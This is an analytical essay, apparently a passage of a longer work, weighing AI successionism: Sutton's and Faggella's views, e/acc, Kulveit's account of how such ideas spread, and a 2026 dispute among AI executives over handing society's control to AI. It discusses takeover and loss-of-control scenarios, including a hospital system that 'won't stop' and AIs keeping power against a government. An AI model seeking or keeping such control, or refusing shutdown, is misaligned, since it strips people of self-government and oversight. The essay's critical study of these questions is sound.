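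The remark in the last row probably doesn't mean that Sutton has softened his view. Alfred Lin, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, asked him whether humans would become irrelevant if Oak Lab succeeded. Sutton answered, "I don't think that's true at all", and added that the world would become more exciting and interesting for humans. He had been talking to the firm about investing that day, so he had a reason to be reassuring, and Lin immediately said that he and his colleagues didn't think humans would become irrelevant either. Sutton's answer is also compatible with succession, since people could have interesting lives in a world that machines run.

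### What his answers leave open

Sutton has come closest to a value judgement on extinction in his Wall Street Journal remarks. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, he said that there is nothing sacred about human DNA, and that if humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he thought it would be OK. This is a conditional version of the strong claim. He didn't say whether he thinks humans are holding the universe back, or who would be entitled to judge that. His remarks go beyond a forecast, but they don't show that he wants humanity wiped out.

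In the four-outcome comparison, Sutton seems happy with humans and successors together, and his remarks about the universe suggest that he would rank successors alone above humans alone. But nobody in these interviews asked him to rank the outcomes, or whether he would press a button that made replacement avoidable. His dislike of off buttons suggests he would refuse, but it concerns control over minds that already exist. Someone could object to switching off an AI and still prefer that nobody had built it.

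It is also unclear what evidence would change his mind. When he told Jacobin that the light of humanity could go on, he listed our understanding, our intelligence and "our consciousness, if you will". If consciousness is essential, he should stop welcoming machines that turn out not to have it. If understanding and intelligence are enough, he is prepared to see the universe pass to beings that feel nothing, and many people who like his story about pride and offspring would want to know that.

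Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this very important. He didn't explain whether each person must agree or only a majority. Either way, this is hard to reconcile with his four-step argument that succession is inevitable, because if most people refused, succession would either not happen or be imposed on them. He also advises people to pursue their own local goals and not try to steer the whole future. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* argues that this is how succession would come about, because researchers would get the powerful AI they wanted and the AI would then achieve its own goals, perhaps without anyone's property rights being violated. Every choice could then be voluntary even though nobody had agreed to succession.

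## Daniel Faggella's "worthy successor"

Sutton says little about what would make AI successors worth welcoming. Daniel Faggella has made that question his main subject. He runs the market research company Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, according to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*. His essay *A Worthy Successor* argues that the purpose of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any mental task a person can) is to create something fit to take over from us. He was explaining the idea publicly by May 2024, when he discussed it on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI*.

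Daniel Faggella defines a worthy successor as an AI so wise and powerful that you would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide the future course of life. The Center for Genetics and Society reprints this definition from a Wired article, along with his view that creating such a being is the "moral aim" of advanced AI. He requires it to have consciousness and autopoiesis. Autopoiesis is a biologists' word for self-making, which he uses to mean the capacity to keep developing and to bring new kinds of experience and value into the world.

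This is a strong but conditional claim that replacement is welcome if, and only if, the successor qualifies. Someone could accept it and still campaign against every current AI project because they think none will produce a successor that qualifies. The definition is about who decides the future, so it leaves open whether humans would still exist.

Part of the claim is true by definition if a "worthy successor" means one you would gladly prefer. People can still disagree about whether such a being is possible, whether the two traits would make it worthy, and whether anyone should try to build it.

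### Who would judge

The definition depends on what "you" would prefer, and people differ. *A Case Against Successionism for Galaxy-brain Gavin* borrows two characters from a forum commenter. Mundane Mandy wants her friends and family to flourish in their biological bodies. Galaxy-brain Gavin wants intelligence to flourish in the long run and doesn't mind what form it takes. The same AI could be worthy for Gavin and unworthy for Mandy, and Faggella's definition doesn't settle whose preference counts. The essay also argues that even Gavin should prefer humanity, on his own universal grounds, so his approval might not be enough either.

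The definition also counts a preference regardless of how it came about. An AI could make people prefer it by governing a province superbly for thirty years, or just by being very persuasive, as some chatbots already are. One could ask people before they had met the AI, but then they would have to judge it from someone else's description, and the wording could influence their answer.

In practice, the people who build an AI will be the first to judge whether it is a worthy successor. In an interview that Qureshi summarises, a writer who takes an anthropologist's approach to Silicon Valley argues that very few people have the skill to build the most advanced AI, so their personal beliefs carry great weight in decisions that could affect all of civilisation. If they also certify their own AI as worthy, that judgment will not be independent.

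Faggella does seem to want a wider discussion. On the London Futurists podcast he talked about a "Political Singularity", the moment when the public realises that the most important political question is whether to create an AI with godlike powers, and on what conditions. A public vote might well go against him, though, because most voters are probably more like Mandy than Gavin.

### What a test could show

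There is no agreed test for consciousness in machines. Asking the machine doesn't work, because models are trained on people's descriptions of their experiences and could produce similar descriptions without experiencing anything. Looking inside works only if you know what to look for. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation may not be enough for it. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present course but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. If he is right, a successor made of ordinary software would fail Faggella's first requirement even if it sounded wise.

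People who share Seth's doubts sometimes appeal to autopoiesis in its original sense, the way a living cell continually builds and repairs itself. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doesn't see why consciousness should need it, and describes an AI system that would have it in a minimal form. So engineers might be able to meet Faggella's second requirement fairly easily, even in the stricter biological sense, and that might be no evidence that the system meets the first.

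Suppose, generously, that scientists had a test that gave the right answer 95% of the time, and that one candidate system in ten was conscious. Out of 1,000 candidates, 95 of the 100 conscious ones would pass, and so would 45 of the 900 unconscious ones. Nearly a third of the systems that passed would not be conscious. Repeating the test would help only if its mistakes were random. If the test rested on a wrong theory of consciousness, the same systems would pass every time. Doctors can check a blood test against a biopsy, but we have no independent way to tell which machines are conscious, so nobody could discover that the test was 95% accurate.

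The two kinds of mistake have very different consequences. If a conscious AI fails the test, people can test it again later, though they may treat it badly in the meantime. If an unconscious AI passes and takes over, there may be nobody left who could correct the error, or even notice it. Faggella ought to find the second mistake especially alarming. According to Vox, he told an audience in New York that the "flame" of consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is the torch now carrying it. Someone who believes that should want to be very sure an AI is conscious before letting it replace humanity.

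Moral superiority is also hard to test because it can mean either having a life that matters more or behaving better. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel asks whether there could be beings whose lives are worth more than ours, as most people think a human life is worth more than a frog's. Such beings might have much more of something that already matters, such as pleasure. Faggella means something like this when he writes of a being "above man as man is above rodents". But a being whose life matters more doesn't necessarily behave better; humans, for example, can't be relied on to protect rodents' interests.

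A tyrant that was conscious and kept having new ideas would have both of the traits Faggella requires. The word "wise" in his definition may be meant to exclude such a tyrant. Testers could look for that kind of wisdom in how the AI treated others, but they would be testing it while humans could still switch it off, and they need to know how it would behave once humans no longer could.

People may try to define the capacity to expand value with a formula. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* agrees with the post that formulas such as entropy or complexity are dangerous here, since anyone whose calculations favour a uniform cloud of gas or a giant random matrix should be extremely suspicious of them. But the commenter doesn't rule out improvement altogether, and imagines a forest with wolves and bears that never attack people. They would gladly see it replace many lower-quality forests,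 but not every forest on Earth, because variety has value too. Applied to humanity, this is an argument for adding successors while keeping humans.

### Haste and cruelty

Faggella opposes a hasty or cruel transition. According to Wired's account of a symposium he held in San Francisco in 2025, he called the current race to build AGI reckless and warned that humanity might not be ready for what it is building. When the journalist Wright (2026) interviewed him in *AI After Us*, they spent about five minutes on succession scenarios to avoid.

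This is a good answer to critics who fear that careless companies will build something dreadful, a fear Faggella shares. By his own standards, an unconscious AI that seized power next year would be a catastrophe, perhaps a greater one than most people would consider it, because he cares so much about what the universe might otherwise contain. He and someone who wants humans to stay in charge forever could support the same treaty for decades.

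It doesn't answer people who object to replacement as such. Shiller's proposal, in which the last humans grow old in comfort among their artificial children, is neither hasty nor cruel, and Panickssery would still reject it. Faggella's reason for opposing haste also matters. If he opposes it only because it makes an unworthy successor more likely, his opposition ends once an AI passes the test. If he opposes it because people are entitled to decide their own future, the objection applies to a worthy successor too. Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, complains that arguments for AI successors tend to avoid the question of whether replacement should go ahead if the humans alive at the time don't agree to it.

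The condition probably does little to restrain anyone who is already building. Nobody enforces it, and every company would have to follow it, not just the most scrupulous one. If five companies could each build a successor, and each was independently 80% likely to wait for good evidence of worthiness, the chance that all five would wait is only about 33%. Tangermann, in *Perchance to Dream*, quotes Faggella saying that people at the big labs know AGI is "likely to end humanity" but don't talk about it, which he blamed on their incentives. Incentives strong enough to keep people quiet would probably not let them shelve a profitable system over doubts about whether it could feel.

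The idea may even encourage an AI builder. It permits handing over the world only to something worthy, but it also makes the builder's work sound noble by giving it the purpose of creating that worthy thing. Kulveit describes a motte-and-bailey of this kind, in which people defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, but promote the bold claim that whatever succession happens if nobody prevents it will be good. Faggella's condition commits him to denying the bold claim, though his listeners may remember the condition less well than the rest of his argument.

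### The New York symposium

Some of those listeners met in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences, for an invitation-only symposium Faggella organised on the worthy successor. Sigal Samuel described it in Vox the following May. At the earlier San Francisco event, about 100 guests had gathered in a $30 million mansion. Faggella had told Wired's reporter that the event was about the "posthuman transition" and not AGI that serves forever as a tool.

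Samuel could attend only by agreeing not to name anyone she quoted except the keynote speakers. She reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came, as did people from think tanks that help shape the US government's AI policy. Faggella told the room that we could "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions", and got loud applause. (Humans have 23 pairs.)

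Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed with Faggella at the symposium, saying he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson. Over drinks afterwards, Samuel found that some guests didn't call themselves successionists. Some were transhumanists, while others wanted descendants that left humanity behind altogether.

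A biologist wanted to merge people with AI. He would have AI work out how, then "take it off the leash" so that it could direct its own evolution and, through the merger, ours. He accepted that only a select group of humans would survive. A researcher from one of the major AI companies went further and said that "on the cosmic level" he was "okay with" no humans surviving. He reasoned that the human spirit would in some sense live on, because developers had trained the AIs on human text.

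The researcher made the weakest version of the strong claim, that replacement would be acceptable. He also seems to have dropped Faggella's condition. Every large language model has learned from human text, including any that feel nothing and never will, so every existing chatbot would meet his standard. Judging by this remark, he would accept successors that Faggella would have to reject.

However, this is a single remark, and nobody can ask him what he meant by "okay". Readers don't know which company employs him, whether he trains its most powerful models or studies something unrelated, or whether he would say the same with his name attached. Anonymity may have made him franker than he would be in public, but it also let him exaggerate without consequences. According to the interview that Qureshi summarises, "doomer" is Silicon Valley's lowest-status label and people there gain status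 by sounding bold, so he might have spoken cheerfully about extinction over cocktails partly to impress the people he was with.

The guest list is even weaker evidence. Carson attended, and he opposed the whole idea. Somebody from Anthropic or xAI may have come out of curiosity, to argue, or because the invitation was flattering. Nobody seems to have polled the guests. Faggella estimated that most of them disagreed with Carson, but he was the host, guessing about people he had picked. Samuel's article is good evidence that some people who work at leading AI companies hold such views and will voice them to a journalist, but it doesn't show how many.

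Faggella also publishes a series of interviews under the same name, but taking part commits guests to little. For example, the title of *Joe Carlsmith*, his episode with the philosopher, describes the "successor" as a wiser civilisation that uses AI, and humans could happily belong to such a civilisation.

### No allegiance to the biological substrate

Effective accelerationism (e/acc), Guillaume Verdon's movement to speed up AI, has no equivalent of Faggella's condition. Vox quotes Verdon as writing that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". He means that it doesn't favor minds that run on brains over minds that run on chips.

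Taken alone, the sentence is neutral, since having no particular allegiance to something doesn't mean wanting it to lose. But people who are neutral between two things still choose between them based on what else they value, and e/acc values growth in the capture and use of energy. Suppose people could capture 3 units of energy with a piece of land and machines could capture 9. Someone who cares only about energy would give the land to the machines, or to the people if the numbers were reversed. Since machines can be expected to eventually capture more energy nearly everywhere, someone who is neutral about the substrate but prefers growth will favor machines whenever the two compete.

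Where they don't compete, it implies nothing against humans. Someone could join e/acc because they expect fast growth to make people rich. Samuel's summary, that e/acc wants advanced AI as fast as possible "even at the expense of humanity", therefore goes beyond Verdon's sentence, though it fairly describes what his principles imply in a conflict. Her evidence that Sam Altman now supports e/acc is weaker. He posted "you cannot outaccelerate me" to Verdon, which sounds more like teasing than a position on substrates.

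Faggella and Verdon would judge some futures very differently. Unconscious factories that copied themselves from star to star and used all the energy they found would do very well by Verdon's measure, energy capture. Faggella would consider them a disaster, because no consciousness would be left anywhere. He also regards haste as a danger, while haste is more or less the point of accelerationism. A critic who uses the same argument against both men will probably fail to address one man's position.

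### Why the idea might spread anyway

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025), Kulveit proposed that ideas about AI succession may catch on for reasons that have little to do with whether they are true. He starts from predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and tries to reduce its errors. When a person's beliefs conflict, they feel a discomfort that psychologists call cognitive dissonance. An idea that removes the conflict relieves the discomfort, so people adopt it and pass it on. Such an idea can arise without anyone designing it, because people keep recombining old ideas. Most combinations go nowhere, but those that relieve a common discomfort spread.

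Kulveit finds other discomforts around AI besides the conflict in builders who fear their own work but want to be heroes. Becoming obsolete is sad to think about, and a catastrophe is frightening. People want to be on the winning side. They have also learned from several centuries of progress that technology usually makes life better, which is hard to square with the warnings about AI. A belief that resolved all these discomforts would let builders think that they were heroes, that history was on their side and that the future would be good.

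The worthy successor fits this description well. Its builder is the hero of a cosmic story, and becoming obsolete means passing on a torch. Kulveit also quotes a tweet in which Faggella calls "dumb apes forever" a poor ending for life on Earth, which makes the loss seem smaller. But Faggella's condition leaves some of the discomfort, because a builder who takes it seriously has to keep wondering whether their AI qualifies. If Kulveit is right, versions without the condition should spread more easily than Faggella's. The researcher on the hotel balcony had such a version, but one person is weak evidence.

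AI systems may spread these ideas too. Kulveit argues that chatbot personas get more help from people if they claim to be conscious or talk about a partnership between humans and AI, while companies discourage this because they want products that seem harmless. In a later post, *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, he calls cultural evolution running on AI an existential risk. The title refers to 1856 and 1857, when many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle because of a prophecy that the dead would rise and drive out the settlers, and tens of thousands starved. A belief that ruins the people who hold it usually runs short of people to spread it, but software could keep repeating such a belief long after it had ruined the humans.

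The account's weak point is that some successionists may never have felt any dread to relieve. They may have always assumed that progress is good, or have found an argument like Shiller's convincing. The account also risks being impossible to disprove, because Kulveit lists other beliefs that relieve the same tension, such as that the risk is small, and any comfortable belief could be counted in its favour.

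Kulveit's explanation makes at least one testable prediction. Kulveit expects the tension to be strongest in people closest to the development of AGI, so successionist views should be most common among those who both build advanced AI and believe it is dangerous. Builders who think it is safe have less tension to relieve, and so do worried engineers in other industries. A single survey wouldn't be enough to test this, because people who already like the idea of AI successors may be more likely to join AI companies. Researchers would have to survey the same people before they joined, a few years later, and again after they left. If approval of succession rose on the job and fell afterwards, while the arguments people had heard stayed the same, that would support Kulveit's explanation.

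An experiment could better separate the explanations. Researchers could remind a random half of a few hundred AI developers how dangerous their work might be, then ask all of them whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. If people hold the view because they find the arguments good, the reminder should leave approval unchanged or lower it. If they hold it as a way of coping with the danger, the reminder should raise approval. The answers would have to be confidential, since people who won't let a journalist print their names are unlikely to be candid if their employer might see their answers.

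## The November 2026 dispute over handing control to AI

In November 2026, the heads of several AI companies began arguing in public about whether AI should run the world. The argument was about handover, in which people live on but deliberately let AI govern. None of the company heads proposed that humans should die out. Some people used "handover" to mean much less than letting AI govern, so opponents were often talking about different things.

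### From an essay to a quarrel between companies

On 11 November, three weeks after moving to San Francisco, the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo published *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026). It begins with a remark by someone building AI at one of the big labs, who expected an AI, with luck a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He told her this was "not my preferred outcome", but he thought nobody could stop superintelligence any more, and his greatest fear was that everyone might die. Teslo found such views alarmingly common among people who want humanity to survive. She couldn't see what democracy would mean under such an AI, or when most of humanity would get to agree to it.

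The idea was already called "handoverism", and the essayist Scott Alexander had defended it in "Against Against Handover" in October. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises Alexander's distinction between handoverism and successionism. Successionists want AI to rule the Earth even if it overrides human interests. Handoverists put human interests first but think that aligned AIs, meaning AIs that reliably want what is good for people, might serve those interests best if they were in control. On 16 November, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley brought the term to a much larger audience. His definition covered people who think humanity "should—or inevitably will" hand over control, so it included both those who want a handover and those who dread one.

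Two days later, OpenAI published *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay by Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, with a note that the views were his own. He had adapted it from an October lecture at Harvard. The consensus is a widespread belief in the industry that machines are bound to take over from humans in running society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people agree on this because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. He told the audience that he despised it.

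Ball argued that believers in the consensus overestimate how fast AI will displace people. If someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, he said, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. Although this is only Ball's guess, it is a fair reason to doubt forecasts of rapid displacement, but a weaker one to doubt that displacement will ever come. Ball admitted that he could be wrong, and that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" might have to go.

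Other executives also attacked handover. Sam Altman said in November that a cure for cancer is "a terrible sales pitch" if people have to give up all control over the future to get it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

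On 25 November, Axios connected these remarks to Anthropic. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) reported that executives at rival companies were objecting to "a common view inside Anthropic" that people should let superintelligent AI make some of their decisions. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Dario Amodei had often called for human control of AI, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

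Amodei answered on X the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants to "surrender human free will". He wrote that neither efficiency nor security is worth the loss of "legitimacy or self-determination". *Anthropic CEO怒斥让AI接管人类意志说法荒谬，并讽刺同行全在演戏* (凤凰网, 2026) quotes him in Chinese as adding that the argument against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI. He distinguished governing society from completing a particular job, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

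He didn't want to automate every job, either. Another Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), reports him saying that some uses of AI may need to slow down or stop so that society can adapt. He also thought people may want to keep doing some things AI does better, so that they still understand those things. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they talk about human control while selling products that automate as much as his do.

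On 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs jointly cap the intelligence of their systems and raise the cap only once the necessary safeguards are in place, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

On 19 November, Connor Williams argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) that the effective altruism movement was too open to handing the future to AI. He responded to Amodei's denial on 5 December in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026), arguing that Amodei's own writing makes it reasonable to infer that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit.

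### Automating, deferring, delegating and giving up control

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system. At first, the hospital automates a task by having the system write the letters that patients take home, while doctors decide what treatment to give. Next, doctors defer to the system's advice on drug doses, which they usually accept but can refuse. Then the hospital delegates a class of decisions by letting the system set all doses without asking anyone, though the managers could end the arrangement at any time. Finally, the hospital has given up the power to take the decisions back if the managers want to end the arrangement and can't, because the law forbids it, no one on the staff remembers how to set a dose, or the system won't stop.

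The steps can be hard to tell apart. A doctor who has accepted every recommendation for six years has delegated the decisions in practice, even if not formally. A hospital can also lose the power to take decisions back without choosing to, by not training anyone to make them. But the difference between the last two steps matters most, because only the last is disempowerment.

| Statement | Place on the scale | What the context adds |
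|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024: AIs could distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans" | Delegating, perhaps for good | He suggested it as one possible economy, and said the distribution could derive from human values |
| Amodei, November 2024: AIs "will be the leaders" and will order humans around | Delegating | He was predicting who will run research |
| Amodei, February 2026: in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" | Delegating | He has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they decide worse |
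| Amodei, February 2026: democracies may need fully autonomous weapons | Delegating | The need arises if adversaries deploy them first |
| Anthropic slide, 2023: "utopia ruled by god in a box" | Unclear | It comes from an old slide deck that came out in litigation |
| Anthropic employees, via Axios: humanity should often hand over authority | Delegating or giving up | It is unclear which authority, and whether people could recover it |
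| Alexander, October 2026: ask a godlike AI to "arrange the world as you see fit" | Giving up | People would first have to satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned |
| Altman, November 2026: losing "all agency" is a terrible sales pitch | Rejects giving up | Someone could agree and still delegate a great deal |
| Wang, November 2026: no "handover" of society | Rejects AI government | He also finds it hard to imagine people controlling AI that improves itself without restraint |
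| Amodei, 25 November 2026: no surrender of free will | Rejects AI government, accepts automation | He thinks AI that builds its own successors may need limits |

Mills's article quotes Amodei's 2024 prediction that AI systems "will be the PIs, will be the leaders", and will order humans or other AIs around. A PI is a principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a laboratory, and Mills explains that Amodei was imagining a reversal of the usual arrangement between professors and graduate students. The Straits Times leaves out the words about PIs, so its readers could easily think he was predicting who will govern. Principal investigators give orders, but they depend on universities and funders who can close the laboratory.

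His remark about life-critical cases is closer to an endorsement, because "we really want to" expresses a preference. Mills explains the reasoning with self-driving cars. If they prove safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. But regulators can still take a car model off the road. A person can consistently let software brake for them and still refuse to let it choose their government.

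The slide is hard to interpret because its two halves conflict. AI researchers say that an AI is "in a box" when people let it affect the world only through channels they control. A god that rules would leave people very little to control, so it could hardly be confined this way. The phrase might have been a serious plan, a joke, or a description of something its writer considered impossible.

The phrase "free will", which appears in both the Axios headline and Amodei's denial, makes the dispute more confusing. It usually refers to whether a person's choices are really their own. People under an AI government could still choose whom to marry, for example, but they might lose self-government. Amodei could have truthfully denied wanting to surrender free will while supporting that loss, but he also rejected AI government.

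None of the statements in the table is about deferring to AI advice, although that may be the easiest way to lose control. A minister can start approving whatever the AI recommends without announcing a handover. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". People could then keep all their current legal powers but be unable to use them sensibly.

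AI companies already have to distinguish automation from delegation. According to 凤凰网, via TechCrunch, Anthropic said in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. The Straits Times puts Claude's share of contributions in September at over 90%. People can still choose what the code is for. But if Claude also proposes the experiments, interprets the results and recommends what to train next, the people who approve its work may be deciding very little. Amodei wrote that the company doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models "fully autonomously". That leaves open nearly everything short of full autonomy, and he didn't specify where to draw the line.

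Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes a loss that the scale doesn't cover. A friend of Zhou's prompted Claude to optimise a computer-assisted speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, a game the friend had never speedrun, and had a new world record within a couple of days. Nobody had given up any authority, but Zhou felt the same unease as when reading Amodei's and Alexander's descriptions of kindly AIs looking after humanity. Someone can want people to keep doing difficult things for themselves even if every decision remains reversible, and a promise of democratic control doesn't address that wish.

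### How strong the evidence is

Mills's report and Amodei's denial are mostly compatible, because she reported what some employees think and he said what he thinks. If forty people at Anthropic favoured handover and the chief executive opposed it, both accounts could be accurate. Mills would still be wrong to present handover as Amodei's vision, and his denial would still not explain the employees' views.

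Readers can't tell whether the unnamed sources support handover, oppose it or have since joined a competitor. They also can't see the exact words behind "hand over authority", a phrase an engineer might use about automated testing. The sources may still be right, and employees have good reasons to stay anonymous when discussing their company's private debates. Axios told Newsweek that it stands by the story. Castro mentions another Axios report, from the day before, that drew on more than two dozen sources, but it was about whether some unreleased models were too dangerous to release.

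Evidence about other leaders at Anthropic is mixed. Based on a 2025 interview, Parekh lists co-founder Tom Brown as expecting a "handoff", but a person can expect a handoff without wanting one. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024, has disavowed the silent consensus.

The most widely repeated figure in the dispute is Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the labs holds some version of handoverism, with a higher share among people in core roles inside the labs. This is an informed guess based on conversations she had when she was new to San Francisco. Even if she had asked 50 people chosen at random and 35% had agreed, the true share could easily have been from 22% to 48%. The people she met in her first weeks in the city were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

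The figure also depends on what counts as "some version". Parekh says Teslo's range of views includes people who are resigned to handover as a way to avoid something worse, but Williams cites the same estimate as the share who *support* it. If 35 people in a hundred held some version and 20 of those were only resigned to it, support would be 15%. Teslo's figure is a good reason to run a proper survey, but it doesn't show how many people want AI to rule.

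Commercial interests affect both sides. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its chief executive had obvious reasons to reassure investors and a nervous public. OpenAI and Meta compete with Anthropic and gain if customers and politicians think it wants to put machines in charge. Mowshowitz thinks the views Axios attributed to "top AI executives" came largely from OpenAI, and Ball's essay appeared on OpenAI's website. The criticisms could still be right, since a rival can have selfish reasons for pointing out a real danger.

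Amodei had a strong motive to deny the charge, so his denial alone is weak evidence. Suppose an observer thought there was a 30% chance that he favoured handover. If 90% of chief executives who favoured it would deny it in his position, and all of those who didn't favour it would too, his denial should lower the estimate only to about 28%. The detail in his post is more useful because he compared AI rule to autocracy and said that efficiency can't justify either, which gives critics a clear standard to hold him to later.

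Amodei's record before November matters more than the post. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements, after a search that seems to have relied partly on Opus, one of Anthropic's own models. The closest he found to a contradiction was the slide, which he doubts had full corporate approval. But The Straits Times notes that Amodei didn't address his own earlier remarks. Parekh reports that Amodei once named Iain M. Banks's Culture as the closest picture of a good future. Musk's fondness for the same novels is evidence that Musk would accept kind machines making the important decisions, and it would be unfair to read Amodei's differently. Still, Amodei might admire the Culture's wealth and freedom but not its form of government. An interviewer should ask him whether its citizens have given up anything he would refuse to.

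A person can consistently want AI to make life-critical decisions and want voters to be able to reverse that choice. Amodei's position would be contradictory if he had said that AI should keep some political power even after a legitimate government tried to withdraw it. An internal plan for such an arrangement would be stronger evidence against him, as would training Claude to resist a lawful order to give up authority. Anthropic says it trains Claude to do the opposite, and outsiders could test that claim. Lobbying against every law that let governments switch off AI systems would also count against him, but less, because a company may oppose a badly written law for ordinary reasons.

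Williams has a better case for calling support for handover a reasonable inference than for disbelieving the denial. An inference can be reasonable and still wrong, and a later statement that directly contradicts it should count as some evidence against it.

Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that companies are racing to build machines that make people obsolete, and that nobody voted for this or would if asked. This criticism applies even if Amodei sincerely wants elected governments to control AI once it exists, because they had little say in whether he built it. He could reply that elected governments can regulate his company now, and that most technologies arrived without a referendum. That reply is weaker for a technology whose makers think it could end human self-government.

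### Fearing extinction and favouring handover

Fear of extinction can make handing control to AI appealing. *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, including Daniel Kokotajlo, sets out a scenario called "Plan A". Alexander, who helped to present it, describes a future in which scientists get enough time and resources to solve the alignment problem before anyone builds superintelligence. According to Torres, people then willingly hand all power to trustworthy, "virtuous" AIs, which create a utopia and extend it to the stars.

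An example with invented figures shows how someone who would rather keep control could still choose to hand it over. Suppose superintelligence is coming anyway. If people stay in charge of it, there is a 30% chance that they wipe themselves out, perhaps because rival governments use it to fight each other. If they hand control to an AI they have good reason to trust, the chance of extinction is 10%. If this person scores survival with control at 100 and extinction at 0, keeping control is worth 70 on average. Handover is worth 90% of the score they give to living well under AI rule, so they should choose it if that score is above about 78.

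Someone who scores life under AI rule at 85 would choose handover even though they prefer human control and consider extinction a catastrophe, while someone who scores it at 50 would refuse. These two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about handover because they value self-government differently. People who value it equally could also disagree about how well anyone can check an AI's motives. If the risk of extinction under handover were also 30%, handover would offer no safety advantage.

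The example assumes that nobody can prevent superintelligence. If not building it were added as an option and scored at 90, the person who had chosen handover should choose that instead. Many of the participants really disagree about whether superintelligence can be prevented. Teslo's acquaintance at the lab thought it was too late to stop. Mowshowitz believes that the alternatives to handover are either worse or too unstable to last, and that the only plan without these faults is not to build superintelligence. On that view, an executive who promises both superintelligence and lasting human control is promising something that no one knows how to deliver.

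Alexander rejects a permanent ban because it would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". But people could ban it for fifty years and then decide again, and Plan A itself involves waiting for the science. It also isn't obvious why living without a superintelligence would be childhood. Adults usually make their own decisions, and people who ask a wiser being to arrange the world for them are at least as childlike as people who do without one.

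Critics of Plan A focus on how the transfer would happen. Torres says its supporters haven't thought hard enough about the transition and warns that attempting it could lead to war. Torres also says that practically none of the world's 8.3 billion people want AI to take over. Surveys can check that claim, but even a much smaller opposition would cause trouble. "We willingly hand over power" is true only of the people who agree. If the governments of a few leading countries handed authority to AI systems strong enough to run the world, everyone else would lose power without having agreed to it. A nuclear-armed state that objected might threaten to use its weapons while it still could.

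Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI is benevolent. Alexander's condition is that people determine this "to our own satisfaction", and people have often been satisfied by leaders who later betrayed them. More time for research, as in Plan A, would help, but it would still be difficult to test how an AI would rule before it has power.

### Whether a revocable handover stays revocable

Many worries about handover would shrink if people could reverse it. Societies already delegate important decisions and take them back. Parliaments give central banks control of interest rates and can take it back by changing the law. Britain handed considerable powers to European institutions in 1973, voted in 2016 to recover them and left the European Union in 2020. Leaving was slow and expensive but possible, partly because Britain had kept its own parliament, courts and civil service.

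An AI handover could include similar protections. A law might end the arrangement every five years unless voters renewed it. Different AI systems could run the courts and the power grid, so that people could take back one without taking back the other. People could keep the army and the off switches. A truly aligned AI would also presumably return authority when asked, which no human dictator could be relied on to do. Boaz Barak, as Mowshowitz summarises him, hopes people can use AI monitoring to stay in control and keep well-behaved AIs ahead of badly behaved ones. But Barak thinks we are not on course for this, and Mowshowitz objects that it would need a cap on the pace of AI progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set.

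The opposing argument is that the power to take back control would decay even if nobody attacked it. Suppose a country lets AI direct all its air traffic and stops training human controllers. If the controllers' ages are spread evenly over 40-year careers, half will have retired after 20 years and all after 40, even though the law would still allow people to take over again. The AI might also have doubled the number of flights, so even a full staff of the old controllers couldn't handle them.

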